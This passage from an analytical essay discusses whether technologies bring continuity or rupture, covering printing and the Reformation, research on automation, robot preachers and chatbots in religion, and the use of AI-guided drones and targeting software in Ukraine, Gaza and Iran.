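For about sixty years the press mainly helped the Church. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) describes the Church as one of the printers' biggest early customers. The Church ordered liturgical books, papal decrees, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, the certificates that promised relief from punishment for sin. Printers had produced nearly eight million books by 1500, most of them religious. In 1517 Luther attacked the sale of indulgences, and by 1520 his 30 publications had sold over 300,000 copies.

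Cities with a press were more likely to become Protestant, but the press may not have been the cause. A rich, literate, self-governing city would attract printers and might have welcomed Luther without them. Rubin, an economic historian, addressed this using each city's distance from Mainz. Gutenberg's assistants set up the first workshops outside Mainz, and printing spread outwards in rough circles, so nearby cities were more likely to have a press by 1500 simply because of where they were. Rubin then tested whether cities that had a press for this reason were more likely to become Protestant.

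Rubin estimated that an early printing press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. The published version (Rubin 2014) puts the 1600 figure at a minimum of 29 points. Rubin attributes the decline to politics and to the spread of presses to other places.

These are very large effects, and the estimates depend on the doubtful assumption that distance from Mainz influenced religion only through printing. Mainz lies in the middle of the German lands, where Luther's language, his allies and most of the self-governing cities were also found. Rubin controls for many features of each city, but distance from Mainz may still have influenced religion in ways he has not accounted for.

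For *New media and competition* (2019), Dittmar and Seabold collected data on printing in European cities from 1454 to 1600. They found that cities whose printers produced more Protestant books were more likely to change their institutions, and that competition between printers helped to determine what they published. To check that competition was a cause, they used the deaths of printers, which happened at times unrelated to local religion. The related paper *New media, competition and growth*, which covers more than 7,000 firms in over 300 cities, found that after a printer died, his firm printed much less, but newcomers moved in and the city ended up with more competition and more books. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019) concludes that rivalry among printers may have mattered as much as the press itself.

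Many historians think print gets too much credit for the Reformation. In their classic history of the book, Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin called the idea that the press had given birth to the Reformation a "ridiculous thesis". Probably fewer than one in ten Germans could read, and most people heard the new ideas from a preacher, usually a priest who already had a pulpit. City councils and princes had their own reasons to listen, since a Protestant ruler could take over Church property. The emperor Charles V might have crushed the movement, but he made concessions because he needed help against the Ottomans.

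Preaching and print are compatible explanations, because the preachers could read. If a pamphlet reached one priest in a town, his whole congregation could hear its ideas the next Sunday.

Earlier reformers are a better test of print's effect. John Wycliffe attacked the wealth of the clergy in England in the 1370s, and Jan Hus did the same in Bohemia until the Council of Constance had him burned in 1415. Hus's followers then defeated several crusades and kept a church of their own, all before Gutenberg. So a reform movement could survive without print, at least with an army. But the Hussite movement stayed mostly in Bohemia, whereas Luther's ideas reached Switzerland, Scandinavia and England within about twenty years.

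Having a press did not guarantee that a city would become Protestant. Cologne was one of the first centres of German printing and rejected the Reformation, and Venice, which printed more books than almost anywhere in Europe, stayed Catholic. Most plausibly, print let a local revolt spread to the parts of Europe where rulers were willing to allow it.

### Does a divided Church count as continuity?

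Religion itself remained strong. Europeans in 1600 prayed, paid their clergy and fought over doctrine at least as much as their great-grandparents had. Rulers also still wanted the same things. France had fought the Habsburgs on and off since the 1490s, and in 1635 Catholic France joined Protestant Sweden in fighting the Habsburgs again.

But the wars had new sides. No prince could have led a Protestant alliance in 1500, because there were no Protestants yet. French Catholics and Calvinists fought eight civil wars between 1562 and 1598. The Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618 as a revolt of Protestant nobles in Bohemia, killed perhaps a fifth of the people of the Holy Roman Empire.

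Of the continuity claim's four propositions, the one about motives is best supported here. The same kinds of actor also persisted, if "a church" counts as a kind. The claim that institutions adapt is only half right, since the papacy lost much of northern Europe for good before it reformed itself and kept the rest. This passes none of the four tests of a break, except possibly the one on the scale of war. People still chose their wars, rulers still needed soldiers and taxpayers, and nobody gained lasting dominance. A change can therefore count as continuity under these tests even if it divides a continent for centuries.

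Until 1517, printing could accurately be described as merely mechanising the work of scribes. Printers sold mostly the same texts to the same customers, and a bishop could buy indulgence forms by the thousand. Printers then used the same technology to produce Luther's pamphlets. How organisations use a new technology, including AI, while they are buying it to do their old jobs is therefore weak evidence of how their opponents will use it later.

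### Robots and religious decline

Marx, Weber, Durkheim and Freud all expected modern technology to weaken religion greatly, but in much of the world it did not. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) suggests that robots and AI may weaken religion where earlier industrial machines did not. People pray for help with illness, harvests and money, and the researchers think AI competes with God more directly than ordinary science does because many people see it as having powers that ordinary science lacks. They tested the idea in five ways.

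| Who took part | Measure of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2 million people in 68 countries, 2006–2019 | Number of industrial robots | Religion's importance fell about 3% a decade where robots were common and hardly changed where they were rare |
| Over 1 million people in 110 US metropolitan areas, 2008–2016 | Growth in industrial robots | A fall of about 3% a decade where growth was fast, and no clear change where it was slow |
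| 69,021 New Zealanders, 2009–2020 | Importance of programming in a person's job | The odds of believing in God were 45% lower in jobs one standard deviation above average |
| 238 workers at an Indonesian food factory, over three weeks | Workers' own reports of contact with AI | More contact went with less religiosity a week later |
| 1,371 people in an experiment | Reading about advances in AI or in science | Those who read about AI scored 0.7 points lower on a seven-point scale of religious conviction |

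The first two results held after adjusting for income and population, and the one for countries also held after adjusting for mobile phones and electricity. Finding the same pattern in such different places is impressive, but each study has a serious weakness.

Industrial robots are mostly mechanical arms in factories, and few of the people surveyed would have seen one. The number of robots may just reflect some other difference between countries that the controls missed. The New Zealand study used programming as a stand-in for AI, but a web developer in 2010 hardly dealt with AI at all. That study also shows mainly that programmers are less religious than other people. Among the 5,542 people who had answered at least six times, the same person's odds of belief were only about 2% lower at times when they did more programming at work.

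The experiment avoids these problems because the researchers assigned the readings at random. But the science group read about photosynthesis, vitamin D and the part of the brain that produces sign language, then rated whether this strengthened their conviction or made them feel closer to God. Many believers see God's work in nature, so they might have felt closer to God after reading about plants. The experiment would then have shown that nature inspires faith more than ChatGPT does, with no loss of faith in either group. A third group that read nothing would have helped to settle this.

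Even taken at face value, 3% a decade is slow. At that rate, the number of people who call religion important would take about fifty years to fall by 15%. The decline among Americans has been much faster. The Washington Times (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 49% said that religion mattered in their daily lives, down 17 points in ten years. Robots probably did not cause most of that decline.

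A rival explanation comes from a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* by Jörg Stolz and colleagues, which compared generations in more than 100 countries and found that religion declines in a regular sequence. RNS's *Religion is declining worldwide in a predictable sequence, study argues* (2025) explains that people first stop going to services, and that later generations come to think religion less important and finally stop calling themselves members. In many countries this process began long before robots were in use, so automation could at most have sped it up. But the most religious countries have the highest birth rates, and Oxford Sociology's *Global study uncovers common three-stage sequence in religious decline* says that religiosity could increase globally in the short to medium term.

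There is no sign that chatbots are quickly weakening religious belief in the United States, where such an effect ought to have appeared first. According to the survey figures in Church Anew's *The Great Aw(AI)kening*, the share of American adults who call themselves Christian fell from 78% in 2008 to 62% in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and was 63% in 2023–24. Two years is too short to rule out a slow effect.

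### Do believers avoid AI?

Newer studies have examined how religious people feel about AI and whether they use it, but have not repeated these tests. Their findings seem at first to conflict. *God or the machine* (2026) surveyed 1,021 people in Chile and 411 religious Americans, and linked stronger religiosity to more negative attitudes towards AI. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found, in two surveys totalling 695 Americans, that people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlations were moderate, at 0.31 and 0.33.

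Both can be true, since people often use things they distrust. Zheng and colleagues also found that most of the link is explained by religious people asking for moral advice more often from every source, including chatbots. The link was stronger among people who had plenty of other advisers. These believers seem to be consulting AI in addition to their priests and relatives rather than instead of them, though surveys taken at one moment cannot show what happens to their faith afterwards.

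Jackson and colleagues suggested that religion might survive as a source of moral guidance because people dislike machines that make moral decisions. After the Zheng surveys, that dislike seems less likely to protect religion than it did in 2023.

### Robot preachers

Since 2019, a robot called Mindar, built to look like the Buddhist deity of mercy, has given sermons at Kodaiji, a temple in Kyoto more than 400 years old. In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues used Mindar to test whether a machine can do a priest's job.

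They expected it to fail because a robot makes no sacrifices for what it preaches. Someone who says a blue mushroom is safe to eat is more convincing if he eats it. In the same way, the theory goes, priests persuade people by fasting, staying celibate or giving up money, which would be foolish if they did not believe what they preached.

In Kyoto, the researchers gave 1,000 yen (about $8) to each of 398 visitors who had just heard either the robot Mindar or a human preacher, and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Of those who heard the human, 80% gave something, compared with 68% of those who heard the robot. But the researchers had not assigned visitors at random, and only 39% of Mindar's audience believed in a god, compared with 62% of the preacher's. The difference in donations remained when the researchers allowed for this, but the sermons were different too.

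A second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, avoided most of these faults. A robot preached on randomly chosen days and a human on the others, both delivering the same passages from the *Tao Te Ching*. Among the 239 visitors, those who heard the robot donated about a quarter less and found both the preacher and the temple less credible. The study lasted only two weeks and randomised days rather than people, so one or two unusual days could have affected the result more than the number of visitors suggests. In a third study, 274 American Christians read the same sermon online. Those who believed an AI program had written it expected to feel less committed to their faith than the others did (5.4 versus 6.4 on a ten-point scale).

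AI beat champion debaters at political persuasion largely because it wrote more and wrote faster, but a congregation judges the speaker as well as the argument. If the theory about sacrifice is correct, better sermons will not make a machine much more persuasive to a congregation, and this part of religion will be unusually hard to mechanise.

Still, the measured effects are small donations made minutes after a sermon, often by people who had never seen a robot preach. All three studies also took place before millions of people got used to talking to chatbots. Most religious use of AI now takes place in private conversations at night about guilt or grief, which differ from a sermon.

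### Chatbots, churches and new gods

Zheng and colleagues mention millions of people who use chatbots presented as spiritual guides or even gods. Users are divided about them. In online discussions collected by *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), one person asked whether it was a sin to seek clarity from ChatGPT, and another replied that people should turn to God, scripture and human counsel instead. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) found that people who tried AI tools for prayer worried about authenticity. One tool wrote reflections on the user's day, and people felt it had taken over the part that was supposed to do them good.

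Religious bodies have mostly accepted AI as a tool and refused it any sacred role. The Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, warns that putting a human artefact in the place of God is idolatry, and expresses grave concern about weapons that strike without direct human intervention. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025 that he had taken his name partly from Leo XIII, who had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI was bringing another. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant body in the United States, passed a resolution in 2023 that advised against both uncritical enthusiasm and fearful rejection. When the group Catholic Answers put a chatbot priest called Father Justin on its website in 2024, Catholics complained, and the group removed the title "Father" within two days.

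The continuity school would expect all this, as well as the few new cults that have appeared. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, founded a church called Way of the Future to promote a godhead based on AI. He closed it in 2020 and said in 2023 that he was reviving it. There is no evidence so far that any such group has enough members to matter in politics or war.

The more important change may be in ordinary chatbots, which were not designed for religion. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) put questions from people thinking of changing their religion to twenty language models. No model openly urged anyone to convert, but the wording of the answers favoured some changes of faith over others, and this pattern held when the researchers rephrased the questions. The study comes from Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints,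 and from the B. H. Roberts Foundation. *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (Contreras, 2026) describes it and two related studies, which found that models tend to leave religion out when people ask about matters such as grief, marriage and forgiveness.

Nobody has yet measured whether such answers change what people believe. If they do, chatbots could have the opposite effect on religious authority to the printing press. Printing moved control of religious argument from one institution to hundreds of competing workshops, whereas chatbots could give a handful of companies some influence over how a billion people think about God, without the companies intending it. Competition would help less than it did in the sixteenth century if all their models learned from similar text and had similar biases.

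### AI forecasts as prophecy

Some critics also use religion to argue against people who predict a break, saying that they are repeating a very old story. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made this case in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) by comparing popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both sets of writers feel trapped in a bad world and a weak body, and expect that a new world will soon replace this one and that the faithful will live there for ever in better bodies. In Moravec and Kurzweil, people get there by copying their minds into machines.

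Scaruffi (2018) puts the argument more bluntly in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, calling belief in the Singularity, a moment when machines far surpass human intelligence, a new religion for people who have given up the old ones. He says they react to news of it as believers once reacted to news of the Messiah, with fear of damnation and hope of immortality. Even Axios' *As always, humans will seek God*, which starts from continuity and imagines that being human in 2035 means what it always has, goes on to describe AI as an omnipotent God whom people will never match.

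The comparison helps explain why the same believers often both hope for paradise and fear extinction, and why some of them care so much about living until the great day. It may also help predict what they will do if the day does not come. William Miller, a New York farmer, convinced tens of thousands of Americans that Christ would return by October 1844. When Christ did not return, many left the movement. Others decided that they had the right date but had misunderstood the event, and some of them founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

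Prophetic language is almost useless as evidence for or against a forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that you give a forecast of a break a 10% chance. You think there is a 90% chance that its supporters would talk like prophets if it were true, because immortality and extinction are religious subjects, and an 80% chance if it were false, because people like such stories. Hearing them talk that way should then move you from 10% to about 11%. The comparison with religion does weaken the argument that a forecast is credible because many people believe it, since people would have been eager to believe it anyway.

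Scaruffi half concedes the point when he writes that it is "debatable" whether the new faith is more realistic than the old ones. We can only debate that by looking at machines. Miller based his prediction on the Book of Daniel, and no experiment could have shown that he was wrong before the predicted day arrived. A claim that AI will be able to do a certain job by a certain year can fail in public, and its supporters can give reasons that an engineer can check. Some versions of the Singularity are too vague to test this way, and they deserve the comparison with Miller more than the others.

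A prophetic story can also contain a correct technical forecast. In H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), nations ruined by a war fought with "atomic bombs" set up a world government and live in peace, much as a golden age follows destruction in an apocalypse. The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932, worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the next year, and later helped to start the American bomb project. The world government never came about, but a critic who had dismissed the book as religion in disguise would have missed its correct forecast of nuclear weapons.

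## What do the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran show about AI so far?

Armies in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran have used AI to steer drones and draw up target lists, so these wars are the most direct evidence for or against the continuity claim. The debate started a little earlier, with larger drones that contained hardly any AI.

### The case against a drone revolution

By 2020 many analysts thought armed drones had begun a revolution in war. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues identify three claims behind this belief. The first is that drones are hard to see on radar, so they get through air defences and help the attacker. The second is that they are cheap and simple, so they let weak states and armed groups catch up with strong states. The third is that they strike accurately from far away, so armies will no longer need soldiers to fight at close range.

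Calcara and colleagues answer with a version of Biddle's theory of land warfare, in which skilled soldiers survive modern firepower by spreading out and hiding. They argue that air defences have been so deadly since the 1960s that aircraft must above all avoid exposure to them. Each side therefore tries to find the other while staying hidden. Pilots fly low, jam radar or send decoys ahead, while defenders switch off their radar, move their launchers and camouflage them. As sensors improve, so do the ways of hiding from them. Drones face the same problem as other aircraft, and they are often slow, with a radio link that the enemy can jam. Against a competent defence they need support from expensive equipment and highly trained people, which weak states lack. Soldiers on the ground can also hide from drones, so the attacker still has to send in soldiers to find them.

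Calcara and colleagues tested this on the wars in western Libya (2019–20), Syria (2011–21) and Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in 2020. In all three, they found that air defences, jamming equipment and skilled people mattered more than believers in a drone revolution had acknowledged. In Libya, for example, both sides had foreign drones, and the balance shifted after Turkey sent air defences, jammers and specialists, as well as aircraft, to the government in Tripoli.

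In Nagorno-Karabakh, the believers' favourite example, most of the Armenian air defences that the drones faced were old Soviet systems. Azerbaijan tricked the crews into revealing their positions by flying obsolete biplanes overhead without pilots. One account described the drones as a "magic bullet", but Azerbaijan still needed infantry, who climbed to the hill town of Shusha on foot, to win the decisive battle.

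### Small drones in Ukraine

The study covered only large drones, those weighing more than 600 kilograms at take-off, which include Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2s. The TB2s bombed Russian columns heading for Kyiv in early 2022 but had much less success once Russia set up its air defences properly, as the theory would predict.

By contrast, many of the drones that later filled the front weigh a few kilograms and cost a few hundred dollars. The most important is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through its camera and crashes into the target. It has about six times the range of the most advanced anti-tank weapon, according to *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

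Small drones are also easy to stop. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces neutralised over 48,000 tactical drones that month. But CNAS points out that a cheap drone does not have to survive, because an army can buy another.

UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) gives figures for autumn 2026 from Robert Brovdi, commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch. He reports that the branch carried out 435,700 strike missions, which hit about 188,000 targets and killed or wounded 50,289 Russian soldiers. More than half the missions apparently hit nothing, and there were almost nine missions for each casualty, although many were aimed at equipment. Brovdi puts the average cost of a casualty at $1,050. If each mission had used a $100,000 missile,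 the autumn's strikes would have cost over $40 billion.

Troops can still hide from drones. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* that when Russian troops attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk under fog on 13 November, the drone branch's daily count of Russians hit fell from 688 to 437. That is only one day, but it is what Calcara and colleagues would expect.

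In Ukraine, drones have mostly helped defenders, because attackers have to gather and move in the open. The believers had expected drones to help attackers. By September 2026, the "kill zone", where drones can hit almost anything that moves, had reached 20 kilometres from the front. Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults, according to The Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026).

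Two Ukrainian commanders have spent years looking for a way to advance through this zone. The Irish Times' *Can Ukraine break the deadlock at the front?* (2026) describes their method. They cut the Russian troops' supply lines, attack their drone teams, and then send in armour accompanied by Ukrainian drones. In late August, two tanks covered in anti-drone cages drove up to a village and fired on the houses. The tanks drew the Russian drones while infantry went around the side. Ukraine says the attack helped it retake about 200 square kilometres. These tactics resemble those that Biddle says armies had learned by 1918.

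Ukraine has therefore confirmed most of what Calcara and colleagues argued. Their weakest claim is that drones will not help the weaker side much. Ukrainian volunteers have bought and built cheap drones in large numbers, and the country has used them to hold off a much larger enemy. But CNAS found that Russia quickly copied Ukraine's best ideas, so the drones did not give Ukraine a lasting lead.

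### How many casualties drones cause

Ukrainian officials have given several figures for the importance of drones, and they measure different things. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, says drones make over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put their share of the damage at about 60% in early 2026 (Kyiv Post, *Syrsky*). Drones accounted for 32,739, or about 70%, of the 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026, according to General Staff figures reported by The Kyiv Independent.

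The casualty figure is the most useful, because a strike can miss or hit an empty truck. But it comes from one side in the war, and casualties from drones are counted differently from casualties from all weapons. Drone units film each hit and submit the video for checking, and they earn points that they can exchange for more equipment. They therefore have good records but also a reason to overcount. The total for all weapons is harder to verify. If it is too high, the true share for drones is larger than 70%.

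Ukraine's tallies do not always agree. Ukrainian officials said in November that their forces had hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but the General Staff had counted only 3,213 since the invasion began (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). This may be because "hit" does not always mean "destroyed".

The independent Russian outlet Mediazona counts Russian deaths from obituaries, funeral notices and similar records. By December 2025 it had confirmed about 156,000, according to Kyiv Post. This minimum supports the view that Russian losses are enormous, but it cannot show which weapons caused them.

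Even allowing generously for error, the change since 2024 is large. That year, CNAS concluded that artillery still dominated the battlefield and that drones mattered most for spotting its targets. Less than three years later, drones probably cause most of the casualties themselves.

### Ground robots and the need for infantry

Trucks cannot safely drive through the kill zone, so both sides now use small tracked or wheeled robots to deliver food and ammunition. Ukraine's robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The great majority were supply runs, though the robots also evacuate the wounded, lay mines and shoot.

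Attacks by robots alone are still rare and can fail badly. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes an assault that Russian drones defeated. Axe doesn't expect the defeat to matter much, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and a later attempt might get through. That is possible, but Russia can also build more drones.

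Robots have not ended the need for soldiers. *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press report from October, quotes a deputy commander near Pokrovsk whose battalion was at about half strength while its sector had doubled in size. He thought it needed at least twice as many men to hold its positions, plus a reserve to replace casualties. Some of his troops had spent up to a year at the front. Ukraine had about a million people in uniform, but only a small fraction were at the front. According to Fedorov, about 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left without permission, and two million men were avoiding service.

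The same report can support the opposite conclusion. A battalion at half strength with twice the ground to cover would once have lost that ground, and drones are a large part of why it hasn't. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) found machines holding more and more of the front. But Ukraine turned to them because it was short of men, and its commanders still want more men because soldiers have to occupy cellars and tree lines, and keep watch when bad weather grounds the drones. An officer told Reuters that infantry now often act as observers and leave the killing to drones.

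The machines protect some soldiers much better than others. Brovdi says 82 members of his branch died in the whole autumn. Ukraine does not regularly publish its total losses, but President Zelensky said in February 2026 that about 55,000 of its soldiers had died since the invasion and many more were missing. Outside estimates are considerably higher. Vladimir Putin says Russia has about 700,000 men fighting in Ukraine. At the rate Ukraine claims for September, Russia would lose that many in fifteen months, so it has to keep recruiting.

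### How much of the fighting is autonomous

Most of the AI in Ukrainian drones works only at the end of the flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test that reporters watched outside Kyiv. A pilot flew the drone by hand, selected a moving car on his screen, and let go of the controls once the software signalled that it had locked on. A small onboard computer, trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, then tracked the car and flew the drone into it.

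Armies want this because jamming is worst near the target, where the drone is flying low and is already likely to lose its signal. If the software can finish the attack alone, cutting the radio link no longer saves the target. The Ukrainian manufacturer says its guidance unit makes a drone two to five times as likely to hit and adds 10 to 20% to the price, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. If those figures are right, the unit cuts the cost of each hit by at least 40%, which explains why the technology is spreading.

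Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since January, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. This does not show what share of all strikes used AI. The ministry also tested units from seven firms. To pass, a drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from more than 500 metres away, and hit it without a pilot's help in at least two of three attempts. Six firms passed, according to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026). Soldiers will decide on each mission whether to use the function.

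A person has chosen the target for a drone of this kind, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Making it autonomous may require only different software, since the airframe, camera and computer can be identical. Both armies are trying this. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) is about the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, in which drones were free to destroy anything in a given area. Zelensky has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

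### The attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Other outlets have since described this as the first known killing of civilians by drones outside their operators' control. Their accounts are based on *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times investigation published in August (Kramer, 2026).

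The original wording is narrower. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told Kramer that it would be the first documented case of a *Russian* drone with *self-targeting* AI killing civilians. Weapons outside anyone's control have killed civilians for a long time. Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at Britain in 1944. Nobody could steer them after launch, and they killed about 6,000 people there.

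The evidence for autonomy is fairly good. Investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas, so no operator could have watched their video. The drones carried small commercial computers made by Nvidia. Officials said that the computer from the fatal attack was not encrypted, and that they could read the terrain images it used to navigate and the code listing the objects it was trained to attack, such as propane tanks. Nvidia confirmed the computer's model from the newspaper's photographs.

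Most of this still depends on Ukrainian officials. The reporters examined debris from two other drones that failed to explode, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the article does not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three people.

The software also decided less than the headlines suggest. People had decided to attack a civilian petrol station in a city, and Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that particular one. When it arrived, it was supposed to pick the exact point to hit, most likely a propane tank. It flew into a wall before reaching the tanks, and that crash caused the deaths. The drone was an autonomous weapon by the definition used so far, but it had chosen among objects at a place that people had already chosen.

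### From sensor data to a list of targets

In Gaza and Iran, AI did most of its work before any weapon took off. Armies have more drone video, satellite images and intercepted calls than analysts can look at, and software searches this material for possible targets. The defence analyst John Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an essay published in Noema in August 2026, describes the American platform, the Maven Smart System. In outline, such a system works as follows:

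1. Sensors collect data. Maven combines nine major kinds of source, including video, radar and intercepted signals.
2. Recognition software marks anything that resembles what it has learned to look for, such as a missile launcher, and scores how close the match is.
3. The software groups reports that seem to concern the same object, and compares them with databases of known sites and people.
4. It ranks the candidates and produces a list with locations.
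5. An officer looks at each entry, considers the risk to civilians, and approves or rejects it.
6. After the strike, sensors examine the site again to find out whether to attack it a second time.

The Israeli systems that journalists have described mainly cover the third and fourth steps. According to +972 Magazine and the Guardian, one called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings as targets, and another called Lavender scores Gaza residents on how closely they resemble known militants. The Israeli military rejects this description. It told the Guardian, according to the Hindustan Times, that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence.

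The military has been more open about speed. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. Bombing campaigns used to slow when planners ran out of known targets, and software has largely removed that limit.

A long list will contain many mistakes if the software is looking for something rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that two million people live in an area and 30,000 of them are fighters. Software that correctly flags 90% of the fighters, and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, will list 27,000 fighters and 19,700 other people. To keep errors to a tenth of the list, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 650. According to +972, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war, and officers accepted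 it knowing that it was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that rate, it would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, before any corrections by the officers who approved the targets.

Arquilla blames AI guidance, to a significant degree, for the deaths of tens of thousands of innocent people in Gaza. AI's effect is hard to measure because people also set the rules for using its target list. +972's sources said that commanders at first allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, which the military disputes. If the sources are right, the same software with a stricter limit would have led to far fewer deaths. But without the software, commanders might not have identified so many junior militants to bomb.

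### The air war on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Arquilla writes that they hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks. US Central Command, which ran the American part of the campaign, announced at the time that about 5,000 targets had been hit in the first ten days, which suggests a similar rate.

From this rate he calculates that each target received just under three minutes of consideration, but this assumes that a single team examined them one at a time. Fifty teams working in parallel could have spent more than two hours on each target, and planners had chosen many of the targets before the war. His worry is better founded for the US Air Force's goal of 1,000 targets an hour, which would give even fifty teams only three minutes per target.

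On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, next to a Revolutionary Guards compound. Arquilla says it killed 150 people, 120 of them children, and that people have blamed AI for using data from before the school opened about ten years earlier. In March the New York Times reported that the preliminary findings of an American military inquiry also pointed to outdated intelligence, and that officers had used this intelligence to draw up the coordinates.

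That supports Arquilla's point about old data, but not the claim that AI caused the mistake. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps and databases, with no AI involved. Arquilla also blames the Air Force's obsession with speed. That is less convincing for a fixed target on the first day of a war the attackers had planned in advance, since somebody had time to look at a recent satellite image. AI may make an old error less likely to be caught, because a coordinate from an impressive system looks as if someone has already checked it.

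Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped his forces sift data in seconds and that humans would always make the final decision on what to strike. Arquilla agrees that humans were involved, but doubts they did more than defer to the software.

Arquilla's judgement that the bombing achieved no strategic success depends on what the aim was. American officials counted the missiles, ships and factories they had destroyed, and by that standard the campaign achieved a great deal. Arquilla asks whether it made Iran submit, and it clearly did not. The first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and within two weeks the regime had replaced him with his son. Earlier theorists of air power also wrongly expected destruction to bring surrender. AI can find bunkers faster, but their locations do not show what would make a government give in.

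### Evolution or revolution?

The CNAS report concluded in 2024 that drones had transformed the battlefield in Ukraine through evolution rather than revolution. It accepted that they might revolutionise war once they became more autonomous and better connected. Some of the facts behind its conclusion have since changed.

| What CNAS observed in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Humans piloted most drones throughout the flight | Humans still choose most targets, but software flies the final stretch more often |
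| Artillery dominated the battlefield | Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, by Ukraine's count |
| Drones worked in small teams without broad networks | Some drones relay each other's signals, and one operator may oversee several |
| Each side quickly copied the other | Russia flies AI-guided drones and is trying similar assault tactics |
| Neither side had a decisive edge | The front has hardly moved |

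Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, still sees evolution in warfare rather than revolution. He says people often declare military revolutions but few arrive, and notes that knights and pikemen fought alongside gunpowder weapons for hundreds of years. His example fits the survival of infantry and the return of a few tanks. It fits the speed of change less well, since drones took only a few years to go from supporting artillery to causing more casualties than it does. Gunpowder also transformed war eventually, so a slow start does not rule out a revolution.

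The historian Phillips O'Brien argues in *Yes, We Are In A Revolution In Military Affairs* (July 2026) that the revolution has only just begun and that nothing can stop it. He traces the idea to Soviet writers of the 1970s, who thought that longer-range, more accurate weapons would fundamentally change war. He respects Biddle's objections, but thinks many other sceptics simply belonged to armed forces that were comfortable with their old ways. He says the wars after 2001 helped these sceptics, because fighting insurgents put the emphasis back on soldiers on the ground.

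O'Brien is probably right about the motives of some sceptics, but evidence from the front supports his conclusion better. Ukraine meets all four of Krepinevich's conditions for a revolution. It has the new technology, has built it into weapons, fights in new ways, and has reorganised to put a drone company in every battalion and a drone battalion in every brigade. Krepinevich also expected effectiveness to rise at least tenfold. That gain would show only against an enemy that had not made the same changes. An army from 2021 that drove to the front in columns of trucks and tanks would probably lose most of them before it met any Russian soldiers.

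Kofman and CNAS give more weight to the effect on the war as a whole, and the evidence on that effect favours them. According to figures that Zelensky cited in the Associated Press report, Russia had taken about 980 square kilometres since the start of 2026 and Ukraine had retaken about 820, a difference of less than 0.03% of Ukraine's territory. Analysts told The Irish Times that talks were still more likely than a military victory to end the war. Arquilla holds both views. He argues that Ukrainian drones have transformed how troops are supported in battle, but insists that the same technology did nothing to make strategic bombing work in Iran.

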